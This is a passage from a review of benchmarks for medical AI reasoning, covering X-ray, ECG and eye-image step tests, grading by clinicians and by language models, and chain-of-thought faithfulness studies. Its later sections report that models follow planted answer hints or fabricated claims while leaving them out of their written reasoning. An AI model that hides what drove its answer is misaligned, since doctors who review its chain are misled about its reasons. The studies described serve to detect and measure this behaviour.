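Even this step depends on an accurate outline of the heart. If the outline were 70 pixels too wide, the true ratio would be 0.495 and the heart would be normal. The threshold also applies only when the X-ray beam enters through the patient's back. In portable films, the beam usually enters through the front, which magnifies the heart's shadow.

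A clinical expert reviewed the outlines for all 1,200 cases in the benchmark, but some of the thresholds look doubtful. CheXStruct labelled the angle at which the windpipe divides as abnormal in 76% of about 122,000 films. It seems unlikely that so many patients have an abnormal windpipe, so the normal range of 40 to 80 degrees may be too narrow or the measurement may be inaccurate.

The method also works only for shapes and distances. It can't measure opacities or pleural effusions, so it could check the invented patient's heart but not the oedema or the fluid.

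Lee and colleagues ask a model for a diagnosis and then take it through four stages. The model chooses the criterion it used, picks out the relevant structures on marked copies of the film, selects the range that contains the measurement, and makes a final decision. A wrong answer ends the test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best but completed only about 17% of cases, passing two of the four stages on average. GPT-4.1 completed 8%, and the larger version of MedGemma completed 3%.

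Models often identified the right criterion but couldn't find the structures. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the heart and the width of the chest 75% of the time, but the trachea and the midline only 48%.

Lee and colleagues also asked models to state the value they had calculated, and checked whether it fell in the range they had just selected. It did in 68% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers conclude that models often estimate the measurement instead of calculating it. If so, a ratio in a model's chain of reasoning may not come from any measurement.

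When Lee and colleagues supplied labelled landmarks, coordinates and instructions for the calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 56% of cases. It completed none when it had to apply the same method to a new film without help, but this was a harsh test because they drew the new film from cases the model had already failed.

### Finding the evidence in a heart tracing

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from twelve angles, called leads. Each heartbeat produces a small P wave, a sharp QRS complex and a T wave. Many diagnoses depend on the timing and shape of these waves, so ECGs are well suited to step-by-step scoring.

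*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) derives its reference steps from the ECG signal. A neural network marks the waves, and a program measures them and turns the measurements into findings. For example, if the PR interval (from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex) exceeds 200 milliseconds in most beats, the program records a prolonged PR interval. Logic diagrams validated by three specialists then connect combinations of findings to 17 diagnoses. The benchmark has over 6,400 cases, and in all of them the program's diagnosis matches the original label. Oh and colleagues left out borderline cases, so these should be easier than everyday ECGs.

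The wave detector found essentially every QRS complex, but their check of its boundaries was loose. They counted a boundary as correct if it was within 150 milliseconds of an expert's mark, while some of the benchmark's answer options are only 10 milliseconds wide. More reassuringly, two physicians who didn't see the program's output chose the same measurement ranges in 93% to 100% of questions.

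For each finding that a diagnosis requires, the model goes through four steps:

1. It chooses the criterion to examine.
2. It says whether the finding is present.
3. It locates the finding, which can mean choosing the leads, the stretch of the recording or the range of the measurement.
4. It decides whether the evidence so far confirms the diagnosis, rules it out or is insufficient.

The depth score measures how far the model gets through the steps. Steps 1, 2 and 4 are worth one point each, and the questions in step 3 share one point. Suppose a patient has left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction that widens the QRS complex. A model chooses QRS duration as the criterion, correctly says that it is prolonged, and finds a QRS complex in the recording, but selects the wrong range for its duration. It scores 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5 for this finding. Oh and colleagues then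 give the model the correct answers and move on to the next finding. If it scores 4, 1 and 2 on the remaining three findings, its average depth is 2.375.

No model averaged much above 2. The highest completion rate, meaning the share of cases with every step right, was about 7%. It rose to 11% when Oh and colleagues stopped counting some premature diagnoses as errors. Guessing would complete about 0.2% of cases.

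They also compared three of the models with the two physicians on a smaller set of cases. These are the percentages of correct answers for two of the models and both physicians on 73 cases from one of the two source collections:

| Task | ECG-R1 | Gemini 3 Flash | General practitioner | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose before the steps | 84.9 | 67.1 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Choose the criterion | 85.2 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
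| Say whether the finding is present | 73.1 | 61.0 | 89.6 | 93.4 |
| Choose the leads | 53.7 | 68.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Choose the stretch of recording | 25.7 | 53.3 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Choose the measurement range | 29.9 | 36.4 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Decide on the evidence so far | 35.7 | 67.0 | 86.8 | 92.3 |
| Get every step right | 8.2 | 6.9 | 56.2 | 71.2 |

ECG-R1 is the most relevant model here because it was trained on staged chains of reasoning about ECGs. It diagnosed these patients almost as accurately as the physicians did, but could hardly ever show where the evidence was. Its score for choosing the right stretch of recording was close to chance for four options. The completion rate is a strict measure because it requires every step to be right, and the general practitioner also fell short in 44% of cases, but the gap between the model and the physicians is still very large.

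The answer options don't seem to be the main problem. When ECG-R1 had to write the time interval or the measurement itself, its completion rate on the full collection fell only slightly, from 6.4% to 5.8%.

Oh and colleagues also ran the test with no ECG and with another patient's ECG. Accuracy on the initial diagnosis fell to between 50% and 56%, so the models do use the recording to diagnose. But the depth scores stayed at 72% to 91% of their normal values. Gemini 3 Flash completed 6.8% of cases in the same collection with the right ECG and still completed 5.4% with the wrong patient's. Most of its few complete chains are therefore very little evidence that it can read an ECG. Oh and colleagues conclude that the models take a general impression from the recording and don't locate the details.

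### When the correct steps are supplied

When Oh and colleagues supplied all the correct steps and asked only for the final diagnosis, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 64% to 92%. Hulu-Med, a medical model, went from 57% to 99%. In S-Chain, correct descriptions of brain scans also led to a diagnostic accuracy of 99%. Oh and colleagues also ran a control without the image, which S-Chain lacked. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93% with the correct steps and no ECG, so the text alone was enough to reach that accuracy.

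As with S-Chain, this is encouraging for checking answers, but the high scores are not evidence that the model can connect what it reads to the recording.

ECG-R1 did much worse when given the correct steps, falling from 86% to 23%. It often answered that further findings were required, though it already had all of them. With only "yes" and "no" as options, its accuracy was around 90%. Oh and colleagues attribute the fall to training on a narrow set of instructions. The unfamiliar format may also have caused some of its errors in the earlier steps, which makes its low completion rate less conclusive.

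The newest general-purpose models in this benchmark, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from December 2025. The models that Lee and colleagues tested date from the first half of that year or earlier. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores don't show the best that models can do now.

### Six stages in eye disease

Many clinical steps, such as choosing a treatment, can't be checked against a measurement. *X-PCR* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer sequence of such steps with 177,868 questions about eye images. A model judges the quality of the image, locates the anatomy, describes the lesions, diagnoses the disease, grades its severity and recommends what to do. Wang and colleagues tested 21 models and 41 eye doctors at three levels of experience. The table shows percent accuracy at each stage, and the last column shows the percentage of cases with all six stages correct.

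| | Quality | Anatomy | Lesions | Diagnosis | Severity | Decision | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.9 | 88.1 | 81.0 | 73.1 | 61.7 | 54.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6 | 84.1 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 58.1 | 37.4 | 0.8 |
| Residents | 90.8 | 80.7 | 69.8 | 63.7 | 53.9 | 47.2 | 8.4 |
| Specialists | 97.8 | 90.1 | 85.3 | 80.1 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 62.5 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline in the models' scores across the stages to growing difficulty and to early errors that carry forward. Difficulty must explain a good part of the decline, since the specialists' scores also fell, by 27 points compared with 44 for GPT-5.

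The last column is harder to interpret. If errors at different stages were independent, multiplying the six accuracies would predict it. For the specialists this gives 31%, but they completed 62% of cases, so their errors evidently cluster in a few difficult ones, as one would expect. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it gives 9%, but the reported figure is 0.8%. Its errors would have to be spread out so that almost every case contained at least one, which would be strange. This could be explained if some stages contain several questions and the model has to answer all of them correctly. Either way, the scores for single stages seem a safer basis for comparison.

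Some of the questions also came from the models under test. For the first five stages, GPT-5 generated the questions from existing labels and Gemini 2.5 Pro audited them. Ophthalmologists wrote the questions for the last stage, and a second ophthalmologist reviewed a fifth of all the questions. GPT-5 may have had an advantage on the questions it wrote, though it also led on the last stage.

A score for severity or treatment here shows that the model chose the same option as the reference, but not whether it would have written that step, or a reason for it, without being asked.

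### Clinicians as graders

Clinicians can instead read the reasoning that models write on their own. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, ran DeepSeek-R1 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It answered 93 correctly, and a clinician on the team reviewed its reasoning, focusing on the seven errors. In one, the model recognised that the patient had a blocked leg artery but chose surgery, skipping the heparin (a drug that prevents further clotting) that should come first. A doctor who knew the usual sequence could have spotted the mistake in the reasoning.

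Reasoning chains that led to wrong answers averaged 8,118 characters, compared with 3,648 for right answers. Moëll and colleagues suggest treating chains longer than about 5,000 characters as a warning sign. However, seven errors are too few to set a threshold, and harder questions probably produce both longer chains and more errors. If the pattern holds, the chains that most need checking also take the longest to read.

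Another of the seven errors involved a three-week-old baby who was vomiting bile. According to Moëll and colleagues, the model reached the correct explanation in its reasoning chain but then gave a different answer. A doctor who read both would have noticed the conflict. The paper also describes this chain as fixated on the wrong diagnosis, which is hard to reconcile with the first description. The clinician knew that the answer was wrong, which may have affected how the team read the chain.

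A blinded study avoids some of these problems. In *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning chains for 200 fertility patients. The prompt included the doctor's diagnosis and treatment plan, and the model had to write reasoning that led to them. Developers build many report-derived training chains the same way.

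Liu and colleagues compared three prompts. One had no examples, one had five randomly chosen examples with brief reasoning, and one had six examples that doctors had selected and written out in detail. Two senior fertility doctors scored each chain of reasoning from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced it. For clinical accuracy, the averages were 3.85 with no examples, 3.91 with random examples and 4.18 with selected ones. The scores for logic and for use of the patient's information followed the same order and were higher, between 4.18 and 4.66.

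The selected examples were more detailed, more varied and slightly more numerous than the random ones, so the study can't show which difference mattered. It does suggest that expert-written reasoning can improve synthetic chains without the expense of having experts write thousands of chains.

One couple in the study carried a gene for a serious brain disorder and needed genetic testing of their embryos. When given no examples or random ones, the model wrote that the couple could use conventional fertilisation because the man's sperm was normal. But they needed the sperm injected directly into the egg to keep stray DNA from contaminating the genetic test. The model's reasoning would be sensible for a couple who didn't need the test, and a non-specialist could easily have accepted it.

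In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues (2026) divided the management of kidney patients into nine steps, from summarising the problem to planning for deterioration. Four nephrologists, who didn't know which model they were grading, scored four models on nine published cases. The models did best at summarising the patient and at updating the diagnosis after test results. They did worst at planning treatment and at proposing alternative diagnoses, which routine reports seldom record.

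The nephrologists often disagreed. The reliability of their combined scores was 0.36, where 1 means perfect consistency, and the standard formula for averaging graders implies a reliability of only about 0.12 for a single nephrologist. The scale of the totals is also unclear. Four nephrologists each gave 0, 1 or 2, so the total should be at most 8. Yano and colleagues report an average of 8.00 with a standard deviation of 0.87, but if 8 is the maximum, an average of 8.00 leaves no room for variation. The ranking of the nine steps is therefore only suggestive.

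### Automating the grader

Expert grading is slow, so developers often have a language model do it. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same scoring criteria their two doctors used. Its average scores for all three prompts fell between 3.96 and 4.00 on every criterion. It gave nearly every chain a 4, so its scores did not show the differences the doctors had found.

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, found a way to make such grading much better. Medical experts wrote out the reasoning steps for 500 difficult text questions. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, then took each expert step $s$ in turn and judged whether the chain supported it. If $S$ is the set of expert steps for a question, the chain's score is

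$$R=\frac{\text{number of steps in } S \text{ that the chain supports}}{|S|}.$$

Across twelve models, these scores correlated with experts' manual scores at 0.68 to 0.87. Without the expert steps, the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.27, and the grader's scores were far too high, with every model averaging between 0.82 and 0.91, compared with 0.45 to 0.76 from the experts. This probably explains much of GPT-4o's failure in the fertility study, and is a reason to distrust the near-perfect marks that a language model gave EchoSonar-R's reasoning.

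With the expert steps, grading took about 52 minutes instead of 62 hours, not counting the time the experts spent writing the steps. The grader still made mistakes. The experts had not credited about 15% of the steps that it credited. In one case, it credited an idea that was raised and then rejected in the chain.

The score measures how many of the required steps appear in the chain. It doesn't penalize false statements that a model adds, so a chain with all the right steps and three invented findings could get full marks, even though a doctor would have to deal with those findings.

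A high reasoning score also doesn't mean that the answer is right. MedGemma had the best reasoning score from the experts, 0.76, but answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 scored lower on reasoning and answered 69% correctly. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy is a poor measure of medical reasoning. A simpler explanation is that a chain with three of four necessary steps scores 0.75 even if it goes wrong at the fourth, which may be the only step that matters to a clinician.

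The comparison is also unfair to o3. As Moëll and colleagues note, OpenAI hides that model's reasoning from users. The graders could score only the explanation o3 displayed, which may have left out steps it used.

### What a high mark can establish

High marks are evidence of factuality when the grader can check the steps against the patient's data. Lee and colleagues can compare a stated ratio with a measured one, and Liu and colleagues' doctors had a summary of the patient's record. A grader without the image can judge only whether the text is medically sensible and agrees with the reference, so those marks are closer to a measure of plausibility. Even graders who have the evidence may be too lenient, as the radiologists perhaps were when they gave high marks to CheXthought's trained models, which were often wrong about normal films.

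Marks like these can't establish faithfulness, because a chain that led to a decision and one written afterwards to justify it can look the same to an expert. In the fertility study, DeepSeek-R1 received the doctors' decisions before it wrote its chains, so the chains couldn't be accounts of how anyone had reached those decisions. They still scored above 4 out of 5 for logic with every prompt.

Low marks on a step benchmark are slightly more informative. ECG-R1 usually can't find the relevant stretch of the recording, so if it writes that the QRS complex is prolonged, we have reason to doubt that it located and measured one. This evidence is still indirect, because the network might use the width of the complex in its diagnosis without being able to point to it or choose the right range, much as a person can recognise a face without being able to describe the nose. The benchmark also scores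 answers to set questions, and the model may rely on something else when it writes its own chain.

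## Tests of whether the answer depends on the written steps

Since experts can't judge faithfulness by reading a chain, researchers test it by changing something, running the model again and comparing the results.

### Two experiments from 2023

The method comes from two papers outside medicine. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) changed the input by giving GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B on a new question. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. The reasoning instead justified whichever option the model had picked.

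In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's written reasoning short, added mistakes to it, reworded it or replaced it with filler, then checked whether the model still gave the same answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 when asked for the square root of 144 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" is removed.

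For the invented patient, a researcher running a test like Turpin's would erase the word "PORTABLE" from the film, see whether the diagnosis changed, and check whether the original chain had mentioned the word. In a test like Lanham's, the researcher would keep the film the same and change "the heart is enlarged" in the chain to "the heart is normal in size", then see whether the diagnosis changed. A model could fail the first test and pass the second, since a chain that never mentions "PORTABLE" might still determine the diagnosis.

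Either result of editing a reasoning step has at least two possible explanations. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the step, or it may have worked the step out again from the surrounding text. If the answer changes, the model may have relied on the step, or it may have behaved erratically because the edited text was so unlike its normal writing. Barez and colleagues call separating these last two explanations an open challenge.

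### Planted cues in medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, adding a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when B was wrong. The models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases.

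A model that adopts an answer its user suggests isn't necessarily reasoning badly, but leaving the suggestion out of its written steps is more worrying. Suppose a hospital's software passes a colleague's mistaken diagnosis to the model along with the patient's record, and the model repeats the diagnosis without mentioning where it came from. The doctor would see textbook reasons for the diagnosis and might mistake the model's answer for an independent second opinion.

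Afolabi and colleagues also repeated Turpin's experiment, with B as the correct option in every example. This time the placement had almost no effect, and the models wrongly chose B only 1% to 2% of the time.

In another experiment, the models had to support each reasoning step with a quotation from the question. Afolabi and colleagues then blacked out one quoted passage at a time in the question and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which they take as a sign that the prediction often doesn't depend on the steps. But the deletions remove evidence from the question rather than altering the steps themselves. Exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a careful doctor would often give the same answer with one clue missing too.

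The paper also reports that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them. This compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and each model started with only 8 to 14 wrong answers. Removing steps lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

*Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentioned cues planted in questions about chest X-rays. The cues were a fake opinion from a radiologist, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image. Four radiologists helped to validate the scoring. According to the summary in *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026), cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did, and a model's accuracy was a poor guide to the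 quality of its explanations.

In a larger study, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared two kinds of cue on the same 8,627 text questions. They added either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the fabricated claim and 49% after the assertion. For the smallest of the three models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 63% and 73%. The assertion had little effect on GPT-5.4 when the prompt attributed it to the patient.

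These models write a long chain first and then a shorter response. On a subset of 1,153 questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad checked both for mentions of the cue. For the two models whose chains they could read, only 2% to 19% of chains left the cue out. The responses left out the fabricated claim in 10% to 54% of cases and the bare assertion, which had the most influence, in 73% to 93%.

This difference affects what a doctor can check, because many companies show users the response but withhold the full chain. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a small language model look for answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. When it had the chain of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and a description of the warning signs, it caught 78% of these answers and wrongly flagged 5% of normal ones. With only a response to read, it caught at most 32%. The 78% figure is probably too high, because the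 researchers derived the warning signs from the same data.

### Whether a faithful chain has to mention the cue

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that planted-cue tests wrongly classify incomplete chains of thought as unfaithful. They say that every written account leaves something out, and that omitting one influence doesn't make the rest false.

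Zaman and Srivastava gave three small general-purpose models non-medical questions with planted hints, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". Of the reasoning chains that led to the hinted answer, at least 80% counted as unfaithful by the usual test because they didn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava then replaced each of these unfaithful chains with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many of the settings they tried, and 60% in one. Where the answer changed, the chain had influenced it without mentioning the hint.

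The program that detected mentions of the hint found only 31% of the chains that contained one. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the analysis on chains with no words from the hint, and the result held.

They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the chain. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the same question with the hint. The model writes chain $c$ for the first and $c_h$ for the second, and $p_h$ is the probability it gives to the hinted answer. The two effects are averages over questions:

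$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\,],\qquad \text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\,].$$

The direct effect is how much the answer changes when the hint is added to the question but the original chain is kept. The indirect effect is how much it changes when the hint is left out but the original chain is replaced with the one the model wrote when given the hint.

Suppose a model gives "oedema" a probability of 0.2 for a clear film without the word "PORTABLE". If we add the word but keep the original chain, the probability rises to 0.3, a direct effect of 0.1. If we leave the word out but insert the chain the model wrote when the word was there, the probability rises to 0.7, an indirect effect of 0.5. Most of the word's influence therefore passes through the chain.

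With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. When the hint was metadata that revealed the answer, the direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect.

This distinction is useful for checking. If the influence of "PORTABLE" passes through the chain, the model must have written a finding that supports oedema, such as "increased interstitial markings", when the film does not show it. A doctor could catch the error by comparing the finding with the film, without knowing about the word. If the influence is direct, the findings in the chain could all be correct and the diagnosis still wrong.

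Another of Zaman and Srivastava's arguments is less convincing. They drew many chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a batch mentions the hint. For one model with the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 chains, which they take as evidence that the usual chain is merely incomplete. But the chance can only rise as the batch grows. A model that mentioned the hint in 13% of its chains, independently each time, would reach 89% with 16. A doctor also normally reads only one chain. Zaman and Srivastava do point out that the chance barely rose for the other kinds of hint in the small models, so the measure can separate hints that a model sometimes mentions from those it hardly ever does.

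Linzmayer and Elhadad found a medical parallel to the indirect effect. They took 40 chains in which the 14-billion-parameter model had reached the planted answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each chain at regular points, pasted the first part under the same question without the cue, and had the model finish it 30 times. The planted answer typically became more likely than not about 35% of the way through the chain when the cue was a fabricated claim, and 72% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The unmentioned cue had evidently shaped the text. However, they selected questions on which the cue had a clear effect. They also didn't run the same analysis on normal chains, so the late rise after an assertion may partly reflect how late the model usually settles on an answer.

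Barez and colleagues accept that planted-cue tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but regard any notable amount as dangerous. They disagree with Zaman and Srivastava partly over what "faithful" means. Zaman and Srivastava count a chain as faithful to the extent that its contents affect the answer, whereas Barez and colleagues also require it to disclose every important cause of the answer. A doctor has reason to want both, because checking a chain that doesn't affect the answer reveals little about how the model reached its diagnosis, and the doctor won't know what else to check unless the chain is reasonably complete.

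### Changing the patient and damaging the chain

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the largest medical audit, tested 14 language models on four sets of text-only medical questions, using 30 kinds of edit to the question or the chain of reasoning. Thirteen of the edits change the question, for instance by altering the patient's age or sex, turning "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or replacing "mild" with "severe".

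Xu and colleagues took a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, where the correct option is acetazolamide, and changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B wrote that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness", still reasoned about the acute illness, and chose acetazolamide again.

The Chain-Decoupling Rate is the share of edits with this outcome, in which the chain doesn't mention the new information and the answer stays the same. Xu and colleagues computed it for the 11 models whose chains they had stored, using edits to age, sex, severity and negation. These are the percentages of all 10,615 cases:

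| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the edit | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| Chain doesn't mention the edit | 72.9 | 16.6 |

The rate is therefore 72.9%. A simple program searched each chain for the new word, so it could miss chains that used different wording to reflect the edit. But when a language model judged whether the reasoning used the new information, the rate was almost the same, at 74.3%.

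An unchanged answer is hard to interpret, though, because the original answer was often still right after the edit. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions. Both judged the original answer clearly unaffected or at least defensible in 98.5% of them, and they agreed that it was clearly unaffected in 60%. Acetazolamide is an example, since doctors have also used it for chronic mountain sickness and it remains the best of the four options. The stricter clinician rated 27% of the edited questions as invalid, so some edits may have produced patient descriptions that made no sense.

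Xu and colleagues reply that a faithful chain should mention the new fact even when the answer stays the same. This seems right when the new fact is "chronic", which names a different illness. It is less obvious for age and sex, which seem to account for more than half of the edits in the calculation. If an edit changes the patient's age from 40 to 75 in a question about a broken wrist, a good explanation might not mention age.

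The rate has a more basic problem as a measure of whether the answer depends on the chain. A model that relied entirely on its chain would also keep its answer whenever the chain missed the edit. In the mountain sickness example, the chain describes the acute illness, names acetazolamide as the drug for it, and gives that as the answer. The answer follows from the chain, but the chain is still about the original question. A high rate therefore mainly shows that chains often don't reflect the details of the question.

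That is still a serious problem for checking, though a doctor might notice it. A careful reader who compares the record with the chain will see "chronic" in the record and "acute" in the chain.

Xu and colleagues tested more directly whether the answer depends on the chain by damaging the chain. They cut it in half, deleted a step, changed a number, inserted an irrelevant sentence or swapped two neighbouring steps, then let the model continue. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and 11 models stayed within 1.6 points of their original score. They conclude that the chains are largely "decorative", meaning they don't drive the choice of answer. They add that a decorative chain could still be useful to a reader.

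These edits were mild in that none reversed a clinical finding, and a model that has lost half its chain can write the missing half again. Average accuracy also hides changes that cancel out, because a model that loses five correct answers and gains five others ends with the same score. In Xu and colleagues' results, shortening the chain changed 17% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers and 23% of those from Med42-8B, a medical model. Inserting an irrelevant sentence changed only 1% and 5%, respectively. The chain therefore seems to affect a minority of these two models' answers.

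### Reversing one finding in the model's own chain

Bhowal and Mahanta tested two medical vision-language models, LLaVA-Med and the four-billion-parameter MedGemma, on questions about X-rays and other scans. Each model first wrote a chain of reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o-mini then changed one clinical detail in the chain, such as "enlarged" to "normal", and stated which answer the edited chain implied. The audit did not include this kind of edit. The main results come from about 500 questions per model, nearly all of them yes-or-no.

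They gave the edited chain back to the model in two ways. In the first, they put it in a new prompt under the heading "Evidence" and told the model to rely only on that evidence. In the second, they put it where the model's own chain would normally go, so the model only had to write the answer. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the edited chain implied, as a percentage of cases where that answer differed from the model's previous one.

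| Detail changed | LLaVA-Med, as evidence | LLaVA-Med, as own words | MedGemma, as evidence | MedGemma, as own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence or absence | 42.4 | 86.0 | 71.9 | 74.3 |
| Size | 17.5 | 72.5 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| Left or right | 3.4 | 17.2 | 26.3 | 47.4 |
| All details | 33.3 | 73.5 | 55.9 | 61.6 |

Rewording the chain without changing any clinical fact altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the clinical content. LLaVA-Med's answers appear mostly unaffected by its reasoning when the edited chain is presented as outside evidence, but mostly dependent on it when the same text replaces the model's own chain.

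Telling a model that an edited chain is its own can give a very different result from making the model continue from that chain. When Bhowal and Mahanta presented the edited chain in the prompt as "your own earlier finding", LLaVA-Med followed it only 16% of the time. Making the model continue from the edited chain is closer to normal use, in which the model continues from a chain it has just written.

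The 73.5% and 61.6% are evidence that the answer depends on the chain, but perhaps only in a fairly trivial way. LLaVA-Med's chains averaged 11 words. One reads "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, that sentence is already the answer, so reversing it reverses the answer. Changes to whether a finding was present or absent made up about 60% of LLaVA-Med's cases in this version of the test and 42% of MedGemma's, and the statements changed often restate a yes-or-no answer in this way. A diagnosis that requires several findings would be a harder test.

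Both models were much worse at following a change of side, although there were only 29 such cases for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma. If a chain places a nodule in the left lung but the answer doesn't depend on that word, a doctor who confirms that the nodule is on the left has learned little about whether the answer refers to the same side. Confusing left and right can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong lung.

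A model that looks at the scan again might also be right to ignore an edited chain, because the edit usually makes the chain false. When MedGemma received the false chains as evidence, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 72% to 48%. It changed its answer 56% of the time with the real scan and 68% of the time when a grey rectangle replaced it, so the scan had kept some of the false statements from changing its answer. A model that depends heavily on its chain is easier to check, but an early mistake in the chain is also more likely to affect the answer.

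### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Xu and colleagues found that chains of reasoning had little effect on models' answers, while Bhowal and Mahanta found that two models usually followed their chains. Both results could hold for the same model. It might overlook the word "chronic" in a question and rebuild a chain cut in half, yet still give the answer its chain supports, such as "no" when the chain says the heart is normal.

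The experiments test different connections between the patient's case and the answer. Changing the question tests whether the written steps reflect the facts of the case. Deleting or shuffling steps tests whether the model can recover from the change, which it usually can. Reversing a finding in the steps and requiring an immediate answer tests whether the answer follows the altered steps when the model has no chance to write a correction.

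The tasks also differ. Models can answer many exam questions from general knowledge because the answer, such as the drug for mountain sickness, doesn't depend on a particular patient. A question about a scan requires a fact about that scan, and the chain may be the only text that contains it. In S-Chain, supplying doctors' correct descriptions raised diagnostic accuracy to 99%, which fits this explanation.

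These results suggest that a doctor with the invented patient's film can usually expect the last step of the chain to agree with the answer. They are much weaker evidence that the earlier findings describe this patient, or that different findings would have led to a different diagnosis. CheXthought's masking test is relevant to whether the findings describe the patient, but none of these studies reversed a finding several steps before the diagnosis and measured the effect.

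### Answers with and without steps

A cruder test stops the model from writing any steps. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared 95 language models on 87 tasks that use real clinical text, such as extracting facts from patients' records or assigning diagnoses. Each model was tested twice, once giving only the final answer and once reasoning step by step before answering.

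Of the 95 models, 82 had lower average scores when asked for steps. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 on a 100-point scale and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. Weaker models generally lost more. The other 13 models improved, by 2.2 points at most. Xu and colleagues made the same comparison for nine models on exam-style questions and found a median loss of 0.4 points.

Neither result shows that the chain has no effect on the answer. A chain with no effect should leave the score unchanged, so a drop suggests that the chain makes answers worse. Wu, Xie and colleagues found larger losses when the chains were longer and when they contained fewer of the medical concepts in the record. A clinician who reviewed some of the errors found that models had treated patients' past conditions as current. A doctor could find that kind of error by comparing the chain with the record.

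Part of the drop may come from formatting errors rather than faulty reasoning. Many of the tasks require output in an exact format, and a model may be more likely to get it wrong after writing several paragraphs. The comparison is also less clear for models such as DeepSeek-R1, which normally reason at length before answering even when the prompt asks only for the answer.

### Models before and after training on chains

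These tests provide little evidence about models trained on staged reasoning from clinical reports, because most of the models tested were trained in other ways. Afolabi and colleagues tested general-purpose commercial models. LLaVA-Med and MedGemma were trained on medical images and text, but neither is known to have been trained on staged reasoning. The closest case is HuatuoGPT-o1, which was trained on medical reasoning that did not come from reports.

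Xu and colleagues tested both the eight-billion-parameter version of HuatuoGPT-o1 and Llama-3.1-8B, the model it was built on, which allows a rough comparison before and after such training. The comparison does not show whether the training helped, because the result depends on the scoring method. HuatuoGPT-o1 had a Chain-Decoupling Rate (higher is worse) of 79.5%, compared with 71.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. When a language model judged the chains by their meaning, the rates were 70.9% and 77.7%, respectively.

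DeepSeek's eight-billion-parameter model, which also comes from Llama 3.1 but learned from general reasoning, had a much lower Chain-Decoupling Rate of 50.9%. The rate was lower because the model's answers changed more often without any mention of the edit, in 36% of cases compared with Llama's 12%. Its chains mentioned the edit in 13% of cases, slightly less often than Llama's 17%. A lower Chain-Decoupling Rate can therefore mean that a model is less stable and its chains are no more informative.

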